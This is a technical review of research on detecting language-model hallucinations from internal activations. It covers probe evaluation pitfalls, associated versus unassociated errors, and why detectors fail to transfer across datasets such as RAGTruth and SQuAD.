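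Within-question AUROC doesn't rule out every shortcut. Sharma and colleagues also trained a detector on Qwen's embeddings, which are computed before the first layer runs. It reached a pooled AUROC of 0.82 on TruthfulQA and 0.77 on TyDiQA, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 at the best layer. Embeddings reflect only the answer's words, so most of the TruthfulQA score could come from vocabulary. A within-question score for the embeddings would help show whether vocabulary also distinguishes answers to the same question, but they don't report one.

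Having several answers to each question also makes it easy to contaminate the test set, as may have happened with TruthfulQA's written answers. HARP's released code assigns answers to the training and test sets separately. If 75% of the answers go to training, the chance that a question with ten answers ends up on both sides is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ = 0.94.

When answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can recognise questions from its training data. When Sharma and colleagues kept all answers to a question in the same set, HARP's AUROC fell by between 4 and 13 points. On TyDiQA with Qwen, it fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

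### Before the answer and after it

A probe used before the model answers can only estimate the risk of an error, as with the maths problems, but that estimate is useful for deciding whether to answer or to look something up first. DRIFT's pre-answer probe had pooled AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.87 across three models and four datasets.

Much of the risk that a model will answer a factual question wrongly can be predicted from the question's wording alone. Seo and colleagues gave questions to sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. Without access to Llama, the classifier reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. It could have learned, for instance, that Llama does worse on some subjects, or that yes-or-no questions are easy to get right by guessing.

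On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, a probe on Llama's activations scored an AUROC of 0.89 and the sBERT classifier scored 0.83. When the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.58. The probe's lead roughly doubled, so Llama's activations contain information that sBERT's output lacks, but the score of 0.89 greatly exaggerates how much. Seo and colleagues go too far in treating the difference between the two scores as a measure of the model's "self-awareness", because a larger text encoder might narrow the gap, and differences in AUROC don't divide neatly into information from the question and information from the model.

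Derogar Odolou and colleagues controlled for subject area differently. They paired each fact the model got right with one of the same type it got wrong, such as, say, two people's birthplaces. A linear probe on Mistral-7B's feed-forward neurons, at the last token before the answer, still scored 0.83. Topic can't explain that result, though the fame of the person or place might. On later trivia tests, large random sets of neurons did about as well as carefully selected ones, which suggests that the signal is spread across many neurons.

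The answer adds information, but how much a probe gains from it depends on which token the probe reads. For Mistral on trivia, Orgad and colleagues' probe did worse at the end of the response (0.71) than before it began (0.76), and only the exact answer token gave a clear improvement (0.85). Mrykhin and Malykh's main method inserts a few trainable vectors into the input, which changes how the frozen model processes the text. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC after the answer from 0.76 to 0.86. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the method applied before the answer beat an ordinary linear probe applied after it. All these scores are pooled, so they reward recognising hard questions and understate what a probe gains from the answer.

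### Errors that a model repeats

Repeated sampling can show which errors a model makes by itself and how often, unlike a test that uses pre-written answers. Orgad and colleagues had models answer each trivia question 30 times, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each pattern from the activations of a single answer. The probes easily recognised questions that produced more than ten different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84–0.90 across four models. They were much worse at recognising questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, with an AUROC of 0.59–0.67.

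These scores measure how well a probe can tell one pattern from all the others, so they don't directly give the share of errors it would miss. They suggest that probes detect uncertainty more easily than falsehood. Some repeated errors may be associated hallucinations, in which a strong learned association leads the model to the wrong answer.

Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among the 30 answers to each question. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, this improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried. The gain reached 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions where the model did not favour the right answer. Part of that gain is to be expected, because when the most common answer is wrong, any rule that sometimes picks another answer will sometimes be right. But recognising hard questions can't help a probe choose among answers to the same question, so it must have used something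 about the answers themselves.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) covers only questions about financial reports on which a model gave the same answer eight times out of eight. Agreement between samples can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones here, because it is perfect for every answer. A probe applied before the model answered still reached an AUROC of 0.70–0.73 on one dataset, and giving the probe access to the answer raised this slightly for some models. Of the 5% of answers that Qwen3-8B's probe rated most likely to be wrong, 79% were wrong, but these made up only 17% of all the errors.

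A model can also answer a question wrongly when it can state the relevant facts correctly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B with questions about scientists that depend on two facts, many of which the model can state correctly when asked about them separately. Three detectors based on activations had AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.66. One of them followed the design of Aiersilan's probe, which had scored above 0.99 on HaluEval's written answers. On the questions where Llama could state both facts, that detector improved to 0.73, and another stayed at 0.57. A checker given the scientists' full profiles scored 0.99, so the errors were easy to detect with the facts available.

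## Causal experiments on why some hallucinations look like knowledge

Llama's errors about the scientists were hard to detect even though the model could often generate the facts that contradicted those errors. Three explanations for results like this make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Truth isn't visible in the text, because it depends on facts outside it | Errors are hardest to detect on subjects the model knows least about |
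| "Hallucination" covers several different failures | Detection scores differ a lot between kinds of error, and mixing the kinds makes detection worse |
| A confident error uses the same machinery as correct recall | Errors that come from a strong association stay hard to detect even in a test of their own, and disrupting recall changes them as much as it changes correct answers |

All three could be partly true. Recording activations can test the first two, but testing the third also requires interfering with the model's computation and seeing what happens to its answers.

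### Blocking the subject of a question

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, did this for wrong answers about people. They call an error an *unassociated hallucination* when the model has no information about the person, as when it completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". If the model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace (he was born in Honolulu), the error is an *associated hallucination*, because the two names often occur together. The same association can produce correct answers. Their example is that Obama studied in Chicago, which is a mistake because he taught there and studied elsewhere, but "taught" would make the same point.

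The experiment sorts wrong answers into these two kinds as follows:

1. The researchers took 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into incomplete sentences such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The facts were people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They left out places, because a city, a state and a country can all be correct, so the Obama example is only an illustration.
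2. LLaMA-3-8B completed each sentence. A program compared the answer with Wikidata, and a second language model judged the answers that didn't match.
3. LLaMA processed each sentence again with attention to the subject's tokens blocked, so it had to name a father without knowing whose.
4. The researchers measured how much the blocking changed the model's probabilities for the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence

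JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), with M = ½(P + Q).

P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and the sums run over all tokens. The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and log 2, or about 0.69, if P and Q have no likely tokens in common.

5. The average divergence for correct answers became the threshold. Wrong answers above it counted as associated and the rest as unassociated.

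This gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations were therefore 16% of the errors.

### Detection of the two kinds

Cheang and colleagues then trained separate detectors for each kind of error, using 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the average AUROC over five random splits.

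| What the detector uses | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Last token's activation | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Subject's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

With Mistral-7B, the last token's activation scored 0.92 and 0.63. An ordinary test on the natural mixture of errors would hide this weakness, because AUROC is an average over the positive examples. On that mixture, a single detector with LLaMA's best two scores would get 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 = 0.89.

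Errors about unfamiliar subjects were mostly the easy kind to detect, contrary to the prediction that they would be the hardest. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 94% of all answers were unassociated hallucinations, which detectors find easily because the model's activations contain information that it lacks the fact. In the most popular group, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated. Cheang and colleagues warn that associated hallucinations may be a substantial share of the errors people see in practice, because people mostly ask about well-known subjects. That is plausible, but even in the most popular group they were only 29% of the errors.

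A probe that detects unassociated hallucinations may just be detecting unfamiliar names. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) interprets its probes as measures of familiarity rather than truth, and *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that models recognise names long before they have reliable facts about them. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted correctness better than features of the prompt, such as the category of question, by at most about 3 percentage points, which is within the noise.

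The activations follow the same pattern. In LLaMA's middle layers, the subject's vectors were about 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations than for correct answers, but about the same length for associated ones. The silhouette score between wrong and correct answers was 0.397 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.002 for associated ones. A probe can easily separate some classes whose silhouette score is near zero, but the trained probes also did badly on associated hallucinations.

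Training the model to refuse gave similar results. In one run, Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to answer 1,000 that it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about the same rate as for questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). In a separate run, they trained it to decline questions that had produced associated hallucinations, and it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. Each run was a single pass through 2,000 examples, so longer training might work better.

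### How much the labels explain

Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by blocking attention to the subject, so associated hallucinations depend on that attention by definition. They acknowledge this circularity and address it with two other interventions, corrupting the subject's activations and corrupting those of the last token. Both changed associated hallucinations about as much as correct answers, and changed unassociated ones much less.

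This validation is only partly independent, although they call it independent. Information about the subject can reach the end of the sentence only through attention. If blocking that route changes the answer, corrupting the information before it travels that route should also change the answer.

The labels also sort errors by confidence to some extent. Blocking can't change the output distribution much if the model spreads its probability over hundreds of names with or without the subject, but it will usually change it a lot if the model puts 90% on one name. The poor result for answer probability on associated hallucinations (0.49) is therefore partly a consequence of how the labels are defined.

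Even the 0.69 may owe something to the labels. Every associated hallucination has a divergence above the average for correct answers. Suppose half of the correct answers fall below that average, and the others have divergences similar to those of the associated hallucinations. Then the divergence alone would separate the two groups with an AUROC of

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75.

A probe could therefore reach 0.69 by estimating how strongly the answer depends on the subject, without detecting anything about truth. Using only correct answers above the threshold would remove this advantage.

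Popularity distinguished correct answers from unassociated hallucinations (0.87) but not from associated ones (0.48). Because popularity played no part in the labelling, this result supports the distinction between the two kinds of hallucination. It also means that the two tests differ in difficulty, since a probe can succeed by detecting obscure people only in the unassociated test.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) give a better answer to the circularity objection by setting the strength of the association directly. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, an employer and four other attributes. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on some of these people and tested hallucination detectors at different values of ρ. Linear probes and confidence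 measures both got worse as ρ rose, and most did badly at ρ = 0.9. Training models to decline questions about unknown people also worked less well as ρ rose, and models with a billion parameters were no more robust than models with 100 million.

The experiment confirms that strong associations make errors harder to detect. Cheang and colleagues argue that this happens because the errors come to resemble recall. In the synthetic data, correct answers may also come to resemble guesses, because memorising individuals improves a model's predictions less when it can already predict a birth city from a surname. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that recall of known people got worse as ρ rose.

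They then tested GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA's factual questions. As a stand-in for ρ, they used the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention the entities in the question (A) and those that mention the entities in the model's answer (B),

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If 20 articles mention both and 100 mention at least one, J is 0.2. All the detectors got worse as J rose, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest J, out of five. The models are larger and newer than LLaMA-3-8B, and the grouping doesn't involve blocking attention.

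Training may also turn a model's mistakes into associations. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions whose options included the models' own earlier hallucinations. In a small check of 39 questions that also offered the true answer, the model chose the truth 27 times before training and 15 times after one pass through the data, while its choices of the hallucination rose from 8 to 14.

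### When the right answer is available

An associated error doesn't have to mean that the model lacks the right answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked at the probabilities a model assigns just before it starts a short answer. They added up the probability of every token that could begin an accepted form of the correct answer:

P_mass = Σ P(v), summed over those tokens v.

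For example, one model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "St" 0.12 and "C" 0.13, all of which can begin a name for St Basil's Cathedral. These add up to about 0.50 for the correct answer, but the model wrote "Mos", which had 0.31, because it outputs the single most probable token.

Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a *commitment failure* if P_mass was at least 0.2. Commitment failures made up 16% to 47% of errors in nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, and the share rose with model size.

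That range overstates how often the models had the right answer. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the first token could have begun the correct answer, and the model went wrong afterwards. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability of "Adam" is not evidence that the model had the right answer. Some of these answers may also be correct names that string matching failed to recognise. The clearer cases, in which the first token was already wrong, were 2.9% to 10.2% of all errors.

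In those cases, the most probable token for the correct answer averaged 0.26 in one Qwen model, compared with 0.78 when the model answered correctly. Much of that gap is unavoidable, because a token with a probability above 0.5 is always the model's top choice. Comparing models is more informative. The wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In base models, which have had no instruction tuning, it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Instruction tuning thus seems to make large models give their top token more probability even when it is wrong.

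This account is compatible with that of Cheang and colleagues. Suppose a model gives Chicago a probability of 0.55 as Obama's birthplace and Honolulu 0.30. Answering Chicago would be a commitment failure, because the right answer had substantial probability. It would probably also count as an associated hallucination, because the model produces both cities only through Obama's name, and blocking attention to the name would change the output a lot. A model with the two probabilities reversed would be correct but equally confident. Yeom and colleagues similarly conclude that confident correct answers and confident errors come from the same tendency.

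The two accounts would differ about a model that had learned only the wrong answer to a question. Its error could be an associated hallucination but not a commitment failure. Nobody seems to have measured how many associated hallucinations are of this type. This matters for detection because a probe might be able to use signs of a competing answer, but only if there is one.

Cheang and colleagues used base models, and associated hallucinations may be somewhat easier to detect in the instruction-tuned models people normally use. Yeom and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, probes applied before the answer scored about 0.08 higher on average in instruction-tuned models than in base models of the same size.

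### Errors that another prompt corrects

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) identified errors on questions that a model can answer. They asked each question six times, kept those the model always got right, and then changed the prompt. For instance, adding the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate" changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The changed prompts led to wrong answers on 3% to 14% of the known questions, depending on the model, the dataset and the kind of prompt.

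The model made between 9% and 43% of these errors with high certainty. Linear probes caught these high-certainty errors almost as well as other errors, which seems to conflict with the poor probe scores on associated hallucinations. Methods based on certainty did much worse, partly because the errors were selected for high certainty.

The conflict may arise because Simhi and colleagues include only errors on questions that the model can answer, so the activations may contain traces of the right answer. Cheang and colleagues don't require this. Alternatively, the model's knowledge may be weaker on questions whose answers change with the prompt, and the probe may detect those questions. Checking which associated hallucinations disappear under another prompt would help to resolve the conflict.

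In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted errors using a broader version of this test, with 30 paraphrases of each question and several instructions and sampling settings. If any combination produced the right answer, they called the error a *semantic illusion*. If none did, and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called it a *confabulation*. Semantic illusions made up 62% of the errors and confabulations 36%. But for a typical semantic illusion, Llama answered only 13% of the paraphrases correctly and Gemma 17%, so some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

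When one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, because the model admitted uncertainty at least once on most of those questions. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining confabulations, compared with 36% of the semantic illusions. Among the uncertainty methods, those that read internal states did best on confabulations. This is consistent with the results on associated hallucinations, because a confabulation can be either a guess about an obscure person or a firmly learned falsehood.

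These differences support the view that "hallucination" covers several failures. Cheang and colleagues found further support for this when they trained a detector on both kinds of error together, and its AUROC on unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports different internal patterns for errors on TruthfulQA and NQ-Open, though the questions in the two datasets differ too.

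A similar split appears when a model must stay faithful to a document. The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) caught 76% to 83% of invented information in RAGTruth, but only 16% to 18% of statements that contradicted the source. An invented detail often introduces something the source never mentions, while a contradiction can reuse the source's own words, as when a summary turns "Jones sued Smith" into "Smith sued Jones."

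### Looking for a truth signal in associated hallucinations

No 2026 study seems to have found a clear truth signal within associated hallucinations as Cheang and colleagues define them. Their best probe scored 0.69 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72), which is above chance. They first titled their paper *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025). In the revised version, they turned the title into a question and wrote that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, which fits the evidence better.

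Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. They trained probes on models' own answers to factual questions, then blocked attention to the key words of the question. They call the probe predictions that changed question-anchored and those that didn't answer-anchored. When they gave the model only its answer, without the question, the answer-anchored predictions hardly changed.

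They conclude that there are two sources of information about truth. This is again partly circular, because they chose the question-anchored verdicts for changing when information from the question was missing. A verdict is also more likely to change if the probe was already unsure. An answer that mentions Columbia's state house contains some evidence by itself. But "Columbia" alone is neither true nor false without its question, so the probe must be using something else there, such as how common the name is.

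The distinction did improve detection. Adjusting the attention between answer and question according to the predicted group raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions and from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. But Luo and colleagues didn't report separate scores for associated and unassociated hallucinations, so the gains could all come from the kind that is easier to detect.

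Their question-anchored verdicts mostly concerned popular subjects, where associated hallucinations also occur. For those subjects, a probe may need to read the answer together with the question. Cheang and colleagues seem to have read the last token of the incomplete sentence, before the model answered, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer itself. An experiment that reads the answer tokens of associated hallucinations, and compares right and wrong answers about the same person, could find a signal that isn't reflected in the 0.69. In Kirin's reasoning problems, early activations helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, but added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty.

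## Tests on datasets and domains the detector was not trained on

A held-out split stops a probe from succeeding by memorising its training examples, but the test examples still share the dataset's question format, its labelling method and the habits of whoever wrote the false answers. A transfer test changes some or all of these, so it can show whether the probe learned the property or only something that accompanies it in one dataset.

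In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards on held-out statements of the same kind. On negated versions of those statements, however, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning that they ranked almost every false statement as truer than almost every true one. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers did well on both the original and negated kinds, an advantage that could not be seen from the held-out scores alone.

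### How RAGTruth's mixture of tasks inflates scores

RAGTruth's responses come from three tasks: answering everyday questions from supplied passages, summarising news, and describing a business from JSON data (labelled fields such as "city" and "WiFi"). Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that this mixture makes detectors look much better than they are.

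In the test set, 82% of Llama 2-7B's business descriptions contain a hallucination, compared with 35% of its answers and 34% of its summaries. Suppose a rule flags every business description and nothing else. The three tasks are equally common, so the rule's recall is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.35 + 0.34) = 0.54, and its false alarm rate is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.65 + 0.66) = 0.12. For a detector that gives only yes-or-no verdicts,

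AUROC = ½ (1 + recall − false alarm rate),

which is 0.71 here. The rule never looks at the response.

ReDeEP, the leading detector on this benchmark, scored 0.73. It measures how strongly certain attention heads draw on the source text and how much the feed-forward layers change the model's prediction. It is based on the theory that hallucinations occur when knowledge from training overrides the source. The table compares ReDeEP with simpler detectors on Llama 2-7B, including SAPLMA, the small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell introduced.

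| Detector | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every business description | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

ReDeEP did worse than chance on the business descriptions, but scored higher overall than on any single task. With Llama 2-13B it scored 0.82 overall, compared with 0.81 for the rule. A linear probe on the last token's activation identified the JSON prompts perfectly, so a trained detector can easily learn the same rule.

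Mixing domains lowered the scores of Yeats and colleagues' detectors because every domain had the same share of wrong answers. It raises scores on RAGTruth, where that share varies greatly between domains.

The plain linear probe beat ReDeEP on all three tasks with Llama 2-7B. With Llama-3-8B, it scored much higher than ReDeEP on questions (0.88 against 0.60) but slightly lower on summaries (0.52 against 0.56).

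### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues then tested the detectors on SQuAD, in which the model answers questions using a Wikipedia passage. They used a larger Llama model to judge the answers. SQuAD resembles RAGTruth's question task, so it should be a fairly easy test of transfer.

| Detector, on Llama 2-7B | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.51 |
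| Random forest | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.67 | 0.48 |

SAPLMA scored 0.55 after training on RAGTruth, and ReDeEP scored 0.52. In the other direction, a linear probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.45 on RAGTruth as a whole. ReDeEP has no probe to train, but its tuned settings didn't transfer either. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.62 on a third dataset, Dolly, using settings chosen for Dolly, and 0.50 using settings chosen for RAGTruth.

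Some of this failure may come from the cut-off rather than from how the detectors rank the answers. When a score is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts, it equals recall averaged over the two classes. This formula exactly reproduces the autoencoder detector's reported scores on the three RAGTruth tasks from its recall and precision, and it matches most of the linear probe's reported scores on new data. If every answer in a new dataset lies above the old cut-off, a detector flags them all and gets 0.5 by this formula, even if it ranks the false answers highest. The autoencoder detector flagged every answer in five of its six tests on a different RAGTruth task.

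A change of cut-off can't explain all the poor results. SAPLMA also flagged every SQuAD answer, but its score of 0.55, which reflects how it ranked the answers, is still poor. And someone with no labelled examples from the new domain wouldn't know where to move the cut-off.

### Two detectors called DRIFT

Two unrelated hallucination detectors from 2026 share the name DRIFT, and their transfer results point in opposite directions.

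Hussain and Kantarcioglu built theirs as one of 22 methods that they compared on six datasets. They used twelve models, though only Llama-3.3-70B got the full set of methods. Their DRIFT averages the activations over the response's tokens at four layers, 60% to 85% of the way through the model. For each of the six pairs of layers a and b, it records

[h_b − h_a, cos(h_a, h_b), ‖h_b − h_a‖],

which describes how the average activation h changes between the two. Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions, so this gives 6 × 8,194 = 49,164 numbers, which go into a logistic regression. On HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields, it scored 0.915. SAPLMA scored 0.911, and so did a version of DRIFT that used the activations themselves without the differences. The elaborate part of the design apparently added very little.

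It scored 0.47 on RAGTruth, where most of the other methods were also near chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results include a 0.78 and a 0.39, so they overstate this when they say that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

Transfer between the six datasets was no better. DRIFT's AUROC averaged 0.50 over the 30 pairs of different training and test datasets. The best result was 0.725, when it was trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that probes transfer between datasets of the same type but not between written answers and freely generated ones. Their best result contradicts this, because they classify HaluEval as written answers and HaluBench as generated ones. The AUROC was 0.307 when DRIFT was trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluBench, although both contain generated answers.

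In the transfer experiment, DRIFT scored only 0.64 even when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, HaluEval, compared with 0.96 in the main results. Some of the low scores must therefore have a cause other than the change of dataset.

The other *DRIFT* feeds activations from a middle layer to a small neural network. It trains the network on one of four question sets and tests it on the others, using Qwen2.5-7B and a layer fixed in advance. Most AUROCs were 0.72–0.88 from the question alone and 0.75–0.93 with the answer included, not far below the 0.82–0.87 and 0.87–0.94 for training and testing on the same dataset.

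These four datasets are similar, since they all test what the model remembers, with no passage to read, and GPT-4o labelled all the answers in the same way. The detector scored well even before the model had answered, which suggests that much of what transferred was the ability to recognise questions the model can't answer. A transfer test rules out shortcuts that work in only one of the two datasets, but a detector can still pass by using a shortcut that works in both, such as how obscure the subject is.

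### Other successes and failures

Results from other studies are just as mixed. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tests probes that use a small set of neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tests similar probes on six domains. *Grounding Probes* tests transfer from RAGTruth to HaluEval.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
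| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | Trivia | Biomedical questions | 0.87 |
| | Trivia | Google search questions | 0.72 |
| *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* | One domain | Same domain | 0.78 |
| | One domain | Other domains | 0.56 |
| *Grounding Probes* | RAGTruth | HaluEval questions | 0.84–0.94 |
| | RAGTruth | HaluEval dialogues | 0.68–0.80 |
| | RAGTruth | HaluEval summaries | 0.64–0.70 |

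For three of the four models in *Grounding Probes*, scores were higher on HaluEval's questions than on RAGTruth's. Moving to a new dataset can't improve a probe, so HaluEval's questions must be easier, as the results on written answers suggest. The results on summaries are more informative, because RAGTruth also contains news summaries and AUROC was still 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's. But in *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), a linear probe lost very little accuracy when moved between two collections of news summaries. A shared task is evidently not enough for a probe to transfer well, though it may help.

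Training a detector on several datasets doesn't reliably make it work on new ones. Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of three question sets and tested on the third, and found that neither their method nor a linear probe transferred robustly. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) reports more success with a detector that separates the answer's representation from the question's. After training on three general question sets, it beat SAPLMA on biomedical questions by 10 to 21 points in four models.

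### SpikeScore and follow-up questions

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, designed a detector specifically for transfer. They reasoned that a model which has given a false answer is more likely to contradict itself when the conversation continues. Their method, SpikeScore, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question, then replies to a series of follow-up prompts until there are 20 answers in all.
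2. A SAPLMA probe, trained on a different dataset, gives each answer a hallucination score S₁, …, S₂₀.
3. SpikeScore is the largest value of |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|.

If three successive scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the expression in step 3 is 1.3. If they rise steadily from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, it is 0. SpikeScore therefore increases with sudden reversals but not with gradual change. Adding a constant c to every score also leaves it unchanged, because c − 2c + c = 0. If a new dataset pushes all of a probe's scores up by the same amount, an ordinary cut-off would fail, but SpikeScore stays the same.

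The six datasets cover trivia, common sense, reading, conversation and mathematics. The researchers trained the detector on each dataset in turn and tested it on the other five. The table gives the average AUROCs. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigns to the text it has written.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
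| Difference of means | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Perplexity | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| ICR Probe | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SpikeScore with perplexity | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| SpikeScore with SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

SAPLMA on its own transfers worse than perplexity, but it does better than perplexity when SpikeScore measures only sudden changes. The probe must therefore still contain useful information outside its training domain, and its poor transfer comes at least partly from comparing scores for unrelated questions. Yeats and colleagues had similar success comparing each answer with its neighbours.

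However, ICR Probe, which follows how activations change from layer to layer, does about as well as SpikeScore on the two weaker models and doesn't need 19 extra replies. SpikeScore may also detect hard questions rather than wrong answers, because a model could waver about an obscure subject even when its first answer was right. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would test this.

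Deng and colleagues also derive a lower bound on performance. They observed that SpikeScore's average μ for correct answers was less than half its average for hallucinated ones. Its standard deviation σ for correct answers was at most 0.2μ, and for hallucinated answers it was at most 2.5σ. The difference between a random hallucinated score and a random correct one then has a mean of at least μ and a variance of at most (1 + 6.25)σ² = 0.29μ². By Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how often a variable falls far below its mean, the difference is positive with a probability of at least

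1 / (1 + 0.29) = 0.775.

That probability is the AUROC. The assumptions come from measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, but the AUROCs reported for that model were below the bound for three of the six training sets (0.745, 0.765 and 0.772). The mismatch may arise because the assumptions describe five datasets pooled together, while the scores are averages over the five. The bound holds only where the assumptions do, and checking them in a new domain requires labels.

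Deng and colleagues also tested SpikeScore on answers based on retrieved documents. After training only on conversations, it reached 0.76–0.85 on questions from RAGTruth. This doesn't conflict with the near-chance results above, because they retrieved new passages and had newer models write new answers, which RAGTruth's human labels don't cover.

### Two readings of failed transfer

Researchers have known about the problem since at least *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), which gives two possible explanations. Probes may learn quirks of their datasets that hide a common hallucination signal, or there may be no common signal. One version of the second explanation is that there are several real kinds of hallucination, each with its own direction in the activations.

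Lee and colleagues favour this version because the difference-of-means directions from their three datasets have an average cosine similarity of only 0.12. Transfer should fail when similarity is this low. The classes in each dataset had an average d' of 1.5 along that dataset's own direction. If the noise is the same in every direction, using another dataset's direction would reduce d' to 0.12 × 1.5 = 0.18, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.55. Across six transfers between datasets, the similarity of the directions correlated with the transfer score (r = 0.86). *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) similarly reports that probes transferred only when their directions were aligned.

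But low similarity is compatible with either explanation. Suppose every dataset has the same truth direction t, plus an artefact of its own that is perpendicular to t and to the other artefacts. If each artefact is r times as long as t, the similarity between two datasets is

1 / (1 + r²).

When r is 2.7, the similarity is 0.12. Two datasets could therefore share a good truth direction and still have almost perpendicular difference-of-means vectors, because larger artefacts dominate those vectors.

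To separate the explanations, an experiment has to vary the kind of error and the format independently. For example, a probe could learn to detect invented names in trivia answers and then face two tests:

| Test | If artefacts cause the failure | If kinds of hallucination cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names in news summaries | Fails | Works |
| Real names wrongly linked, in trivia answers | Works | Fails |

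Nobody seems to have run this experiment in full. Lee and colleagues compared two halves of TruthfulQA, but both halves have the same format, so the comparison is inconclusive.

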